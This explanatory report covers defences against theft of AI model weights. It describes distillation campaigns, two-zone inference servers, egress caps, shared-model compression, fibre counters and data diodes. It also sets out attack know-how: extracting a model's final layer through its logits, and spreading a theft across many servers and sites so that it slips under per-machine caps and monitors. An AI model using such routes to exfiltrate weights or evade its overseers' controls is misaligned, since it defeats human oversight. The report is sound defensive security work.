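In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The company's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gave much higher totals:

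| Laboratory accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot simply be added. All of these numbers and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has made similar accusations. According to MeriTalk, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on September 8 that described the extraction of billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

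OpenAI described a smaller campaign that targeted its models' hidden reasoning, the working notes a model produces before its answer. The campaign peaked at 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot but published no technical evidence of the link. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the prompts were attempts and "not necessarily successful". According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators did not break the company's encryption or compromise a database.

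An egress cap does not stop these campaigns because they steal the text that the cap is meant to let through. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At a thousand tokens per answer, that was about 6 gigabytes a day, less than 1% of the one to ten terabytes that a large data centre may send out. A cap low enough to block it would cut off ordinary customers first. Limits on each account do little better. Anthropic counted more than 3,500 accounts at the peak, or about 860 exchanges per account per day, and the heaviest legitimate users generate far more traffic than that. The distillers also spread their requests over several cloud platforms. Anthropic found one reseller that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

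Developers therefore look at who is asking and what they ask for. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, asks users it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and blocks networks of accounts when it can link them to one organisation. It also has Claude summarise its reasoning, so the text a distiller collects is less useful for training.

How well distillation can replace theft is uncertain. Brown and colleagues write that models distilled through queries alone typically perform significantly worse than the models they imitate. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the laboratories' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not say exactly how large they were. According to Tom's Hardware, Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

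The choice also depends on what the thief already has. A laboratory with its own strong model and thousands of processors can train on millions of answers, and may see little reason to risk a break-in. A group without those resources would gain much more from the weights, because it could run them without training its own model.

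## Inference servers that let out only text

Every answer to a customer requires the weights, so a developer can't disconnect them from the outside world, but it can divide its systems into two zones. The inner zone contains the weights and the servers that run the model. The outer zone handles accounts, billing, stored conversations and the connection to each customer. Requests pass in and tokens pass out through a narrow interface between the zones. An intruder who breaks into the outer zone finds no weights there, and one who reaches the inner zone can send data out only through the interface, where the developer can measure and cap the traffic.

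Greenblatt sketched such a design in his Redwood Research post. The outer zone gives each request an identifier and sends both to the inner zone. The inner zone generates an answer, compresses it and returns it under the same identifier. The outer zone then decompresses the answer and delivers it.

### What the interface must exclude

RAND calls for "permitted interfaces", its term for approved ways of working with the weights, from SL3 upward. Even authorised staff are not allowed direct read access to any copy, since anyone who can read the whole file can also copy it. For a public service, RAND suggests an interface that accepts text and returns only the output tokens or the logits, which are the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens.

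This rules out several things that engineers usually take for granted, most obviously access to the model's files. It also rules out remote shells, which let an administrator run any command on a server, including commands that read the weights. Memory dumps are ruled out too. These are copies of a machine's working memory that engineers examine after a crash, and they contain the weights if the machine was running the model. RAND notes that many existing workflows fail its test, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model).

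A much narrower function can be just as dangerous. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position, which someone can call repeatedly until they have all the weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a caller could assemble from millions of responses.

Someone still has to log in remotely to maintain the inner zone. RAND's rules could allow this, because one of its alternatives lets authorised users run any code on a machine with a strict limit on total output. The protection then comes from that limit, and data sent out during the logins has to count towards it.

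### Leakage through raw probabilities

Logits are riskier than RAND's suggestion implies. Some companies used to show customers some of them, converted into probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) used this information to recover the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The final layer is a matrix W that turns the model's internal state into scores:

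scores = W × internal state

The internal state contains a few thousand numbers, while the list of scores has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands. The scores depend entirely on the internal state, so once an observer has as many lists as the state has numbers, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists needed to reach this point is the model's width. Factorising the collected lists then gives W, apart from a linear transformation that the observer can't determine. The widths measured this way were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both.

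OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and a separate feature let customers raise or lower the score of tokens they chose. Both features had legitimate uses, but together they exposed the scores of the remaining tokens. Carlini and colleagues also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 and estimated that extracting their full final layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. They did not extract those layers, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the widths.

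The amount stolen was small. In an open-weight Llama model with 65 billion parameters, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the final layer holds about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer. But the leak came through ordinary responses from the public interface, so an egress cap would not have stopped it.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several defences, including removing the feature that lets customers adjust token scores, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, refusing requests that combine it with probabilities, and adding noise to the scores. Hiding the probabilities is not enough if customers can still adjust the scores. The researchers could then infer the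 scores from the model's choice of token, using about 15 times as many queries.

Raw scores also take up much more space than text. A complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 200 kilobytes at 16 bits per score, while the chosen token takes about two bytes. A cap that let the scores through would have to be nearly 100,000 times higher than one that let out only text.

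### Text that can stay inside

The easiest way to reduce traffic is to stop sending text that nobody outside needs. The outer zone already has the customer's prompt, so the inner zone never has to return it. If a model writes several drafts and a program selects the best, the program can run in the inner zone and send out only that draft. With eight drafts of equal length, this cuts the traffic to an eighth of what sending them all would take.

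The same applies to a model's intermediate reasoning. If it writes 5,000 tokens of working notes and a 1,000-token answer, the developer can send out only the answer. Greenblatt would still store the hidden text for later inspection and have another AI system monitor it. If the published token counts include hidden reasoning as output, the traffic that leaves each day is already smaller than those counts.

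Customers like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, but sending each token separately adds overhead. A token needs only about 17 bits, while the standard internet protocols attach at least 320 bits of addressing and control data to every packet. Greenblatt suggested sending text about every ten tokens and combining perhaps 128 customers' answers in one message, which would make the delay slightly more noticeable to users. He also assumed the developer would write its own simpler protocol.

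### Compressing with a shared model

A language model that predicts text well can compress it. Greenblatt proposed keeping a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would do little harm, in each zone. Before each token of the answer, both copies calculate the same probabilities for the next token. The inner zone then only has to send data identifying the token the stronger model chose. This takes almost no data if the weaker model gave that token a high probability, and more if it did not.

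Arithmetic coding does this by turning the whole answer into a number between 0 and 1. It starts with the full range and narrows it at every token, in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the answer is "It is Paris", and the weaker model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8:

- "It" gets the upper half of the range, from 0.5 to 1.
- "is" gets the first 90% of that half, from 0.5 to 0.95.
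- "Paris" gets the first 80% of what remains, from 0.5 to 0.86.

Any number in the last range identifies the answer. A binary fraction that begins with the digits 10 lies between 0.5 and 0.75, which is inside that range, so the inner zone can send just those two bits. The three token numbers would have taken about 51. The outer zone uses its own copy of the weaker model to draw the same ranges and reads off the token whose range contains the number at each step. (A real message also has to mark where the answer ends, which costs a little more.)

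A token that the weaker model gave probability p carries −log₂(p) bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, one bit for 0.5 and about ten bits for 0.001.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* measured how well this works on real conversations between people and chatbots. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, as the shared model, the compressed text was 0.18 of its original size. Rinberg and colleagues also sorted the conversations into ten topics and trained a LoRA adapter for each. With the adapter for the conversation's own topic, the ratio fell to 0.09, a compression factor of 11. With an adapter for the wrong topic, it still averaged 0.13. In practice a program has to pick the adapter. One given only the prompt picked the right topic just 55% of the time but still achieved 0.10. Code improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10.

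At 0.09, each token takes roughly 1.4 bits, about 14 times the 0.1 bits that Greenblatt hoped for. But he wanted to train the weaker model to imitate the stronger one and also train the stronger one to prefer short, predictable wording. Rinberg and colleagues trained only the compressor, so the comparison doesn't show that his target can't be reached.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that if a model and a day's output are both one terabyte, adapted compression raises the minimum time needed to steal the weights from one day to ten. This holds only if the developer lowers the cap on outgoing data to match the smaller traffic, because otherwise compression leaves more spare capacity for the thief.

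The method requires both copies of the weaker model to produce exactly the same probabilities, which is difficult in practice. Differences in hardware, or in how a server groups its requests, can alter the probabilities slightly, and one mismatch can garble the rest of the answer. A developer can use identical equipment and software on both sides, or restart the compression at intervals so that a mismatch garbles less of the answer, but Rinberg and colleagues call this an open problem. Since inbound traffic doesn't count toward the egress limit, the outer zone could also report a failed decoding and request the answer again uncompressed. If this happened to one answer in a hundred, average outbound traffic would rise only from 9% to 10% of the uncompressed volume. The developer also has to run the weaker model twice for every answer.

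Compression makes it harder to notice when encrypted weights are sent to a customer in place of an answer. The decoder turns random bits into fluent text of about the weaker model's quality. Encrypted weights look like random bits, so the customer would see a mediocre answer and might not complain. To catch the theft, the defender would have to check the text against the stronger model.

### Changing the answer to save bits

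Chatbot customers usually want a useful answer and don't need exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible. Arithmetic coding compressed the original solutions to 0.073 of their size, and the rewrites to 0.039 of the original size. Generating ten rewrites and keeping the most compressible lowered this to 0.034. The rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, but they had lost the predictable phrases that compress best, so rewriting only about halved the compressed size.

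These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.09 for conversations, because worked math solutions are easier to predict. Choosing the most compressible candidate changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the researchers did not test whether short answers were as clear or as useful for learning. A student who wants an explanation might prefer the longer answer.

Their most extreme method sends ten bits per answer. Claude Haiku, a smaller model in the outer zone, attempts the problem and asks ten yes/no questions about its solution. Opus answers them from the inner zone, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions use none of the outbound allowance, because the inner zone can receive them over the inbound link or work them out by running its own copy of Haiku. Ten bits is 0.06% to 0.4% of the size of a full answer from Opus.

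The method recovered 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Here the gap means the problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had not. To see how much Opus contributed, Rinberg and colleagues also had Haiku answer its own questions, which requires no bits from the inner zone at all:

| Test | Problems in the gap | Solved when Haiku answers itself | Solved when Opus answers |
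|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from making Haiku check its work. Opus's answers add nine percentage points in geometry and much less elsewhere, and on two tests the results are worse with them. The 72% is based on only 12 problems. Opus was also given the correct solution when it answered, which would not happen in a real service.

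Better questions help more on some of the hard tests. When Opus also wrote the questions, Haiku solved 51.5% of the programming problems and 13.1% of the expert questions. But Haiku can't reproduce Opus's questions, so those questions would have to leave the inner zone, which would use far more than ten bits. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 100 gave only small and inconsistent gains. In failed attempts, Haiku often checked every step of a wrong approach, or asked about details such as type hints and never mentioned the bug.

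A developer could keep prompts, drafts and reasoning inside today with ordinary engineering. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* says lossless compression between zones could in theory also work now, though mismatches between machines still need a reliable fix. Asking for shorter answers is easy, but it changes the product. The same post says the question protocol isn't ready for production, because it often fails and a service would at least have to detect the failures. Rinberg and colleagues envisage using the protocol where it works and falling back on rewriting, then on lossless compression.

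### Images, agents and researchers

These measurements all concern text. A 1.5-megabyte image uses as much of the cap as 700 uncompressed answers of a thousand tokens, or nearly 8,000 compressed ones. If the inner zone regularly sends out images, they will largely determine the cap.

For some services, the developer can avoid this by generating media on separate servers, as Brown and colleagues suggest. The main model sends a written description or script, and a less sensitive model in the outer zone turns it into a picture or a voice. The script for half an hour of speech is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 100,000 bits, less than a two-thousandth the size of the audio. However, the outer model limits the quality of the picture or voice. If the main model itself has to produce the media, the full output must cross the boundary.

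How much text a long agent session sends out also depends on where the work takes place. An agent may spend hours on plans, commands and failed attempts that its user never reads, and Greenblatt would keep these in the inner zone. That zone would then have to store them under identifiers so that later steps could refer to them, which he expected to be complicated. If the agent operates a customer's laptop, however, every command has to leave. Running its tools at the developer's site avoids that traffic but puts the agent's code closer to the weights, and any tool that can reach the internet gives the weights another way out. A separate zone for tools, with its own egress cap, would be safer than running them on the inference servers.

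Researchers are the hardest group to serve through a text interface, because many of them study or alter the model itself. Greenblatt proposed an intermediate zone next to the weights, where approved researchers could work with the model over a local network. Data transfer would be capped both between the zone holding the weights and the intermediate zone, and between the intermediate zone and the outside.

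In one arrangement RAND describes, trusted researchers could fine-tune the model using two specialised functions, one that runs the model forward and one that returns gradients, the signals used to adjust a model in training. These functions return far more than text, so the lesson from Carlini and colleagues also applies to them. In another, meant for more flexible work, researchers could run any code beside the weights and take out up to one gigabyte a month each.

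Under that quota, one person would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but a group could do it much faster, so the combined total needs its own cap. RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 50 accounts, which together could take out 600 gigabytes a year. That is far above its example of a safe annual total, 1% of the model's size. If the thief needs only a tenth of a one-terabyte model's size, as RAND advises defenders to assume, 50 compromised accounts could finish in two months.

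A gigabyte is also little for some research. In a model with a width of 8,192, the internal state at one layer takes about 16 kilobytes per token, so a month's quota covers roughly 61,000 tokens. Researchers would have to analyse such data inside and send out only the results. For those who need unrestricted access, RAND's remaining option is an isolated room, where they can do anything with the weights but can't connect to a network or carry electronic devices in or out. This costs more and is hard to extend to many people. It also depends on searches at the door, and RAND warns that digital devices may become harder to detect.

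## Enforcing a cap on each machine and on the whole site

Compressed answers and a narrow interface delay a thief only if some device counts the outgoing bytes and holds back any above the cap. Network engineers have built such devices for decades, mainly to share busy links fairly. They are harder to use against an intruder, who may control the machines they are meant to limit.

### How a rate limiter works

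A rate limiter determines whether each packet may leave now. A common method is the token bucket, in which each "token" is permission to send one byte. These tokens are unrelated to the ones a language model writes, so "credits" is a clearer word for them.

The bucket gains credits at a fixed refill rate until it is full. When a packet of 1,500 bytes arrives, the limiter checks whether the bucket holds 1,500 credits. If it does, the limiter removes them and sends the packet. If it doesn't, the limiter either keeps the packet waiting until enough credits have built up or discards it. Over any period, therefore,

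bytes sent ≤ bucket size + refill rate × time.

The bucket size sets how large a burst can pass at full speed. Suppose the refill rate is 10 megabytes per second, the bucket holds 600 megabytes, and the link can carry 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second. After a minute without traffic, the bucket is full. A sender who then uses the whole link drains the bucket at a net 115 megabytes per second, so the burst lasts about five seconds and carries about 650 megabytes. After that, the sender can send only 10 megabytes per second. At most 864.6 gigabytes can leave in a full day, and the burst accounts for less than a thousandth of that.

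A large bucket would undo the protection. With the same refill rate, a thief who found a full bucket holding a whole day's credits could send about 940 gigabytes in just over two hours. The bucket should therefore be small compared with the compressed weights, which may be a tenth of their original size or less.

### Where the limiter sits

A developer can install the same algorithm in several places, which differ mainly in what an intruder must control to bypass it.

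| Place | Traffic it covers | What an intruder must control |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own software | One server | An administrator account on that server |
| The server's network card | One server | The card's internal software, or whoever configures it |
| The switch that connects a rack | All servers in the rack | The switch, or its administrators' accounts |
| The site border | Everything on the links it covers | The border equipment, or its administrators' accounts |
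| A link that can't go faster | Everything on that link | The building, to replace the equipment |

A limit in the server's software restrains faulty programs and careless users, but an intruder with full control of the server can switch it off. Moving the limit to the network card helps only if the card has its own processor and is controlled from outside the server. If the server can reconfigure its card, the intruder can remove the limit there too.

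A cap on the rack switch is an improvement because the switch is a separate machine. But it can't apply a tight cap to all traffic, because servers inside a data centre legitimately exchange huge amounts of data, including the weights themselves when a server starts up. It has to let internal traffic through and restrict only traffic addressed to the outside. An intruder can then send the weights to another compromised server in a different rack, which forwards them. A cap at the site border also limits this route, since everything that leaves by network has to cross the border. Anthropic describes its own controls as network-level restrictions on the flow out of sensitive environments, which suggests that they don't depend on the servers' software.

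A link that is physically incapable of a higher speed caps the transfer rate without relying on trustworthy software. Greenblatt wanted such a link as a last resort, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a hardware-enforced limit its hard cap. The equipment itself must be slow. A gigabit port that an administrator has set to a tenth of its speed is a software limit, since another administrator can change it back.

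Standard network equipment also comes in only a few, widely spaced speeds. A 100-megabit link carries at most 1.08 terabytes a day, so a site that sends one terabyte a day would need two or three of them to handle its busy hours. If compression cut its text to a ninth or a tenth of its original size, the site could use several 10-megabit links, which carry 108 gigabytes a day each.

### Why limits on single machines fail

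Rinberg and colleagues give an example of a fast theft in which 10,000 servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights. It is a good test of per-machine limits. For a one-terabyte model, each server sends 100 megabytes. If the site's legitimate output is also one terabyte a day, each server already sends customers an average of 100 megabytes a day, so the theft adds one ordinary day's traffic to each server. Spread over a week, the theft raises each server's output by 14%.

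A per-machine limit has to leave room for a server that is busier than average. Suppose the developer allows each one 500 megabytes a day, five times its average. The most that can leave the site is then

10,000 servers × 500 megabytes = 5 terabytes a day,

and the model is gone in 4.8 hours. Bursts make it worse. If each server's bucket holds 100 megabytes of credits, the buckets together hold a full copy of the model, and it can leave as fast as the site's outbound links can carry it. On a 100-gigabit link, that takes 80 seconds.

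Lowering the per-machine limits doesn't solve this. To make the theft last 30 days with those limits alone, the developer would have to hold each server to 3.3 megabytes a day, a thirtieth of what its customers need.

A cap on the whole site can be much tighter than the sum of the machines' limits, because servers rarely all peak at the same moment. The table shows how long the theft takes when the thief uses the full allowance of every compromised server, first with the per-machine limit of 500 megabytes a day and then with an added site cap of 1.5 terabytes a day:

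| Servers compromised | Machine limits only | With the site cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 | 20 days | 20 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 4.8 hours | 16 hours |

The per-machine limit stops a thief who controls one server or a hundred, and forces the thief to break into more machines, risking detection each time. The site cap takes effect only above about 1,250 compromised servers, when the extra traffic uses up the half terabyte of daily headroom. The site cap matters more than the table suggests, because identical servers usually share the same flaws, so a thief who can break into one can often break into all of them.

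The theft takes 16 hours only if the thief blocks every answer to customers. A thief who uses only the headroom needs two days, as in the earlier example.

Engineers can nest the limits so that a packet needs credits from the buckets for its server, its rack and the whole site. This is simple if all outbound traffic crosses one device. A large site may have many border routers, in which case a central program has to add up their counts and divide the allowance among them. An intruder who takes over that program can raise every limit at once, so it needs at least as much protection as the routers.

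### Budgets over weeks

A rate cap tracks only recent traffic, so a thief who takes a little every day stays under it indefinitely. To limit the total, a developer can add a monthly budget for the bytes that leave.

The same site sends 30 terabytes in 30 days. Its daily cap would allow 45 over that period, leaving 15 terabytes that a patient thief could use. A monthly budget of 33 terabytes, 10% above the expected total, would cut this to three terabytes, which is still enough for three copies of a one-terabyte model.

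A budget can prevent the theft only if its margin over expected traffic is smaller than the compressed weights. With the 11-fold text compression Rinberg and colleagues measured, the site would send about 2.7 terabytes a month, and a 10% margin would be 270 gigabytes. The uncompressed weights would no longer fit within that margin, but weights compressed to a tenth of their size would. To block the compressed weights too, the developer would have to predict a month's traffic to within 4%.

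Few fast-growing services can keep a tight egress budget fixed for long. OpenAI's API traffic grew two and a half times in less than six months, or about 17% a month, so a 10% margin would have disappeared within weeks. Somebody has to keep raising the budget, and an intruder who can impersonate that person doesn't need to defeat the counter. Requiring two people to approve each increase would help. It would also help to cap the total over the past 30 days instead of restarting the count on the first of each month, since a thief could use up one month's margin on its last day and the next month's the day after.

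Budgets suit research servers much better. At RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour, a month's total traffic is 288 megabytes, and no forecast is needed.

### Several sites with the same model

Popular models run in many data centres, and a thief who has broken into several of them can take a different part of the weights from each. Ten sites, each capped at 1.5 terabytes a day, can together release 15 terabytes a day. A thief who used only the headroom at all ten would have a one-terabyte model in 4.8 hours, the same time as with no site cap.

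The remedy is again to keep a combined total, this time across all sites. The sites' counters can report to a central one, which doesn't have to respond instantly because each site's own cap limits what can leave between reports. The ten sites could send about 104 gigabytes before the central counter registered it if they reported every ten minutes, or about 10 gigabytes if they reported every minute.

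Counting a site's total egress is harder when other companies own some of the machines that hold the weights. According to Anthropic, customers could reach Claude Opus 4.6 directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A combined count would need figures from each of these companies' networks, which also carry many other customers' traffic. In the full report on its ASL-3 protections (safeguards it introduced in May 2025), Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples include multi-factor authentication, code review, audit logs and penetration tests, but not egress limits, though the list may be incomplete. A strict cap in the developer's own data centre does little to protect the weights if a partner's site holds the same weights under a loose cap.

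Sharing one total among the sites also conflicts with reliability. If one of ten sites fails, the other nine each have to carry 11% more traffic, and if one of two fails, the other has to carry double. The developer can either leave that much headroom permanently, where a thief can use it, or raise the surviving sites' caps during an outage, which gives an intruder a reason to stage one.

### Headroom and what happens at the cap

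Most headroom is needed only in the busiest hour. If the cap is constant, a thief can send the most data at night, when the gap between traffic and cap is widest and fewer people are watching. A developer can lower the refill rate at quiet times. If the cap stayed 10% above the expected traffic for each hour, the headroom in the running example would fall from 0.5 terabytes a day to 0.1, and the thief who leaves customers' answers alone would need ten days instead of two. The drawback is that any unexpected surge would hit the cap, even at quiet times.

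A site can also reduce its peak traffic by delaying the results of large jobs until night, since many customers submit jobs that can wait several hours. This moves traffic from the busiest hour to quieter ones, so the cap can be closer to average traffic all day without any customer receiving less data.

When traffic reaches the cap, the developer can delay packets, discard them, or cut the connection until somebody has investigated. Delaying packets is the mildest choice, and customers get slower answers. If demand stays above the cap, however, the queue keeps growing until the limiter has to discard data, and customers' requests fail. Cutting the connection is the strictest choice and lets the thief take the least data, but it also lets anyone with enough accounts shut the service down by requesting very long answers until the site reaches its cap.

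A sensible arrangement could sound an alarm well below the cap, start delaying traffic at the cap, and cut it off if the excess persisted or the budget ran out. Anthropic says its systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to a possible theft. Blocking only the suspicious traffic disrupts customers less than cutting off the whole site, but a person or an automated system has to identify that traffic correctly. The cap continues to limit outgoing data while they decide.

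### Logs, maintenance and false alarms

Besides model answers, data centres often send out logs, performance measurements and crash reports, which engineers collect in a central system elsewhere. If each of the 10,000 servers sent out one gigabyte of logs a day, the total would be 10 terabytes, ten times as much as the text. If the cap exempted logs, a thief could hide far more data in them than in the text. The developer can keep the logs on site and send out only summaries and selected extracts, which should count towards the cap.

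Maintenance fits under a cap more easily, since software updates mostly travel inward and remote logins send out little. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considered not counting the addressing information attached to each message, provided attackers couldn't use it to carry data. He thought guaranteeing this would be harder than counting every bit on the wire. Most exemptions have the same problem, because a program that decides which bytes are harmless is more complicated and easier to fool than one that counts them all.

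In practice, exceptions to the limits accumulate. The largest are occasional transfers of entire models, which need their own procedure. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, referring to its whole security programme of more than 100 new controls and not just the bandwidth limits. The company also reported that introducing the limits required it to learn how data flowed out of its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions regardless of how tight the limits were.

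False alarms limit how closely a security team can monitor individual machines. Suppose a program checks each server's traffic once a minute and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations above normal. If traffic followed a bell curve, each server would set off the alarm by chance about once in 740 checks, or twice a day. With 10,000 servers, the team would receive more than 19,000 false alarms a day. Real traffic has more extreme peaks than a bell curve, so the true number would probably be higher. Checks on the whole site, or over longer periods, produce far fewer alarms but respond more slowly.

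A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Greenblatt's post also appeared, mentioned another technique, which is to monitor the ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic and shut the connection down if it suddenly changes. This works better during ordinary surges, because more customers bring more prompts as well as more answers. If a site receives 20 terabytes a day and sends one, a theft that adds half a terabyte raises outgoing traffic from 5% to 7.5% of incoming traffic. The thief could hide the change by sending the site another 10 terabytes of useless prompts. A new feature that makes answers longer would also set off the alarm, so somebody would have to adjust the expected ratio whenever the product changed.

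### Independent counters at a single exit

Greenblatt's stronger design is meant to work even if an intruder controls every computer in the data centre. People, electricity and data cables would all enter the building through a single guarded entrance, and the rest of the outer wall would be thick concrete. A conductive shell called a Faraday cage would block wireless transmission. Staff would work in groups of five who watch one another, and guards would scan them with metal detectors and X-rays as they left. He acknowledged that storage devices without metal might still get through.

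Outbound data would leave through optical fibre, with splitters that divide the light among several monitors. A splitter is a piece of glass or similar material with no software to hack. Each monitor receives a copy of the signal and counts the bits without needing to decode them, so encrypting the weights doesn't help the thief here.

The monitors should have as little in common as possible. Greenblatt suggested building some of them with entirely different manufacturing processes from the usual ones, in case an attacker had planted a backdoor in common hardware. They would have no internet connection, only a display that staff could read. He thought the task was simple enough for a developer to build many redundant systems from scratch. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of corrupting each of three independent monitors, the chance of corrupting all three would be one in a thousand.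 If all three could be corrupted through the same chip, and the attacker had a one in ten chance of compromising it, the chance would still be one in ten. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the encryption devices between buildings, requiring two in series from different suppliers.

A counter on a split fibre can't stop traffic itself, because it receives only a copy. It has to trigger a switch that cuts the cable, or a person has to read the display and act. If the site relies on a person, how often they check matters, because a 100-megabit link can carry 45 gigabytes in an hour. That is less than 5% of a one-terabyte model, but nearly half of one that the thief has compressed tenfold. This is one reason to combine the counters with a slow cable. With automatic switches, the developer also has to decide how many counters must detect a breach before the cable is cut. If any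 one of them can cut it, an attacker has to corrupt them all to steal the weights, but a single faulty counter can take the service offline.

Inbound traffic is far heavier than outbound, so it needs a fast cable, but an ordinary fast cable can also carry data out. Greenblatt therefore hoped to bring in prompts and software through cables that physically work in only one direction, though he didn't know how easy that would be. One-way hardware already exists, and using it would leave the slow cable as the only outbound one. The counters still wouldn't measure information carried by the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought that preventing leaks through timing might require keeping the intruder from controlling the computers that operate the cable, which is a stricter condition than having one trustworthy counter.

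The design is easiest to apply to a new building. Greenblatt suggested finishing construction before training begins, while people and equipment can still move freely, and imposing the restrictions once there are weights to protect. Alternatively, the developer could train the model in a separate data centre with even tighter limits and carry the finished weights to the inference site. An existing data centre usually has several fibre routes, so that one severed cable doesn't take it offline. Its owner would have to put a counter on each route and cap the combined total, or keep a single route and accept the resulting outages.

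## Data diodes and cross-domain gateways

A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Military networks use diodes to bring in information without letting secrets out, and nuclear plants use them to send out readings from control systems without letting commands in. A diode could provide the fast inbound cable Greenblatt hoped for, and a thief could not use it to send out the weights. But a model with no other connection couldn't answer anyone, so a developer who offers a service also needs an outbound link.

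### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a light source and a detector at each end. A data diode has only a source on the sending side and only a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side cannot send light back, so no software change can reverse the flow, even if an intruder controls the computers at both ends. A firewall offers less certainty because it is software that filters packets on a two-way link, and an intruder who takes it over can change the rules.

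A site that needs traffic in both directions must have a separate path for each. *Diodes*, guidance from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, describes this separation as an advantage because it makes an attacker's task much harder. The manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense (2025) advertises diodes that carry up to 100 gigabits per second, so by its account speed is no obstacle.

### Sending without a reply

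Much internet traffic uses a protocol called TCP, in which the receiver acknowledges data and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. TCP can't open a connection without a reply, and replies can't cross a diode. A diode therefore needs a proxy at each end, a computer that stands in for the party on the other side. The sending proxy accepts the data, acknowledges it as the destination would, and passes it across the diode in a format that needs no reply. The receiving proxy opens a new TCP connection to the real destination and delivers the data.

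*Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, by Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues, describes software they wrote at the University of Arizona for such a link and tested in simulation. The sending proxy acknowledges each message before it is delivered, so if the message arrives corrupted or the receiving buffer is full, the data is lost and the sender is not notified.

Sending data more than once makes such losses less likely. A terabyte fills about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes. If the link loses one packet in a million, about 670 go missing, and one gap can make a software package useless. If the proxy sends everything twice and the losses are independent, the chance that at least one packet loses both copies is about one in 1,500. The extra copies travel inward, so they use none of the egress allowance.

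Another remedy is a very limited return signal. Ogurtsov and colleagues describe David Goldschlag's proposal for a trusted device, called a capacitor, between the two sides. At the end of a fixed period, the device confirms to the sending side that a packet has arrived. If the receiver hasn't acknowledged the packet by then, the device shuts down the link until somebody resets it by hand. A hostile program on the receiving side can therefore only let the normal signal through or stop the link, so it has almost no way to send information back.

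### Gateways and filters

The *Unidirectional Security Gateway and Data Diode Guide* (2022) from OPSWAT, another manufacturer, defines a unidirectional gateway as a combination of hardware and software that ensures one-way transfer. The hardware is the diode, and the software includes the proxies. A faulty proxy can lose or corrupt data, but it can't reverse the transfer because the diode carries light in only one direction.

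Buyers need to check what a security certificate covers. A certification document for one of OPSWAT's optical gateways includes the software modules that send and receive data, but excludes the web interface, the configuration database and the system log (OPSWAT, 2024).

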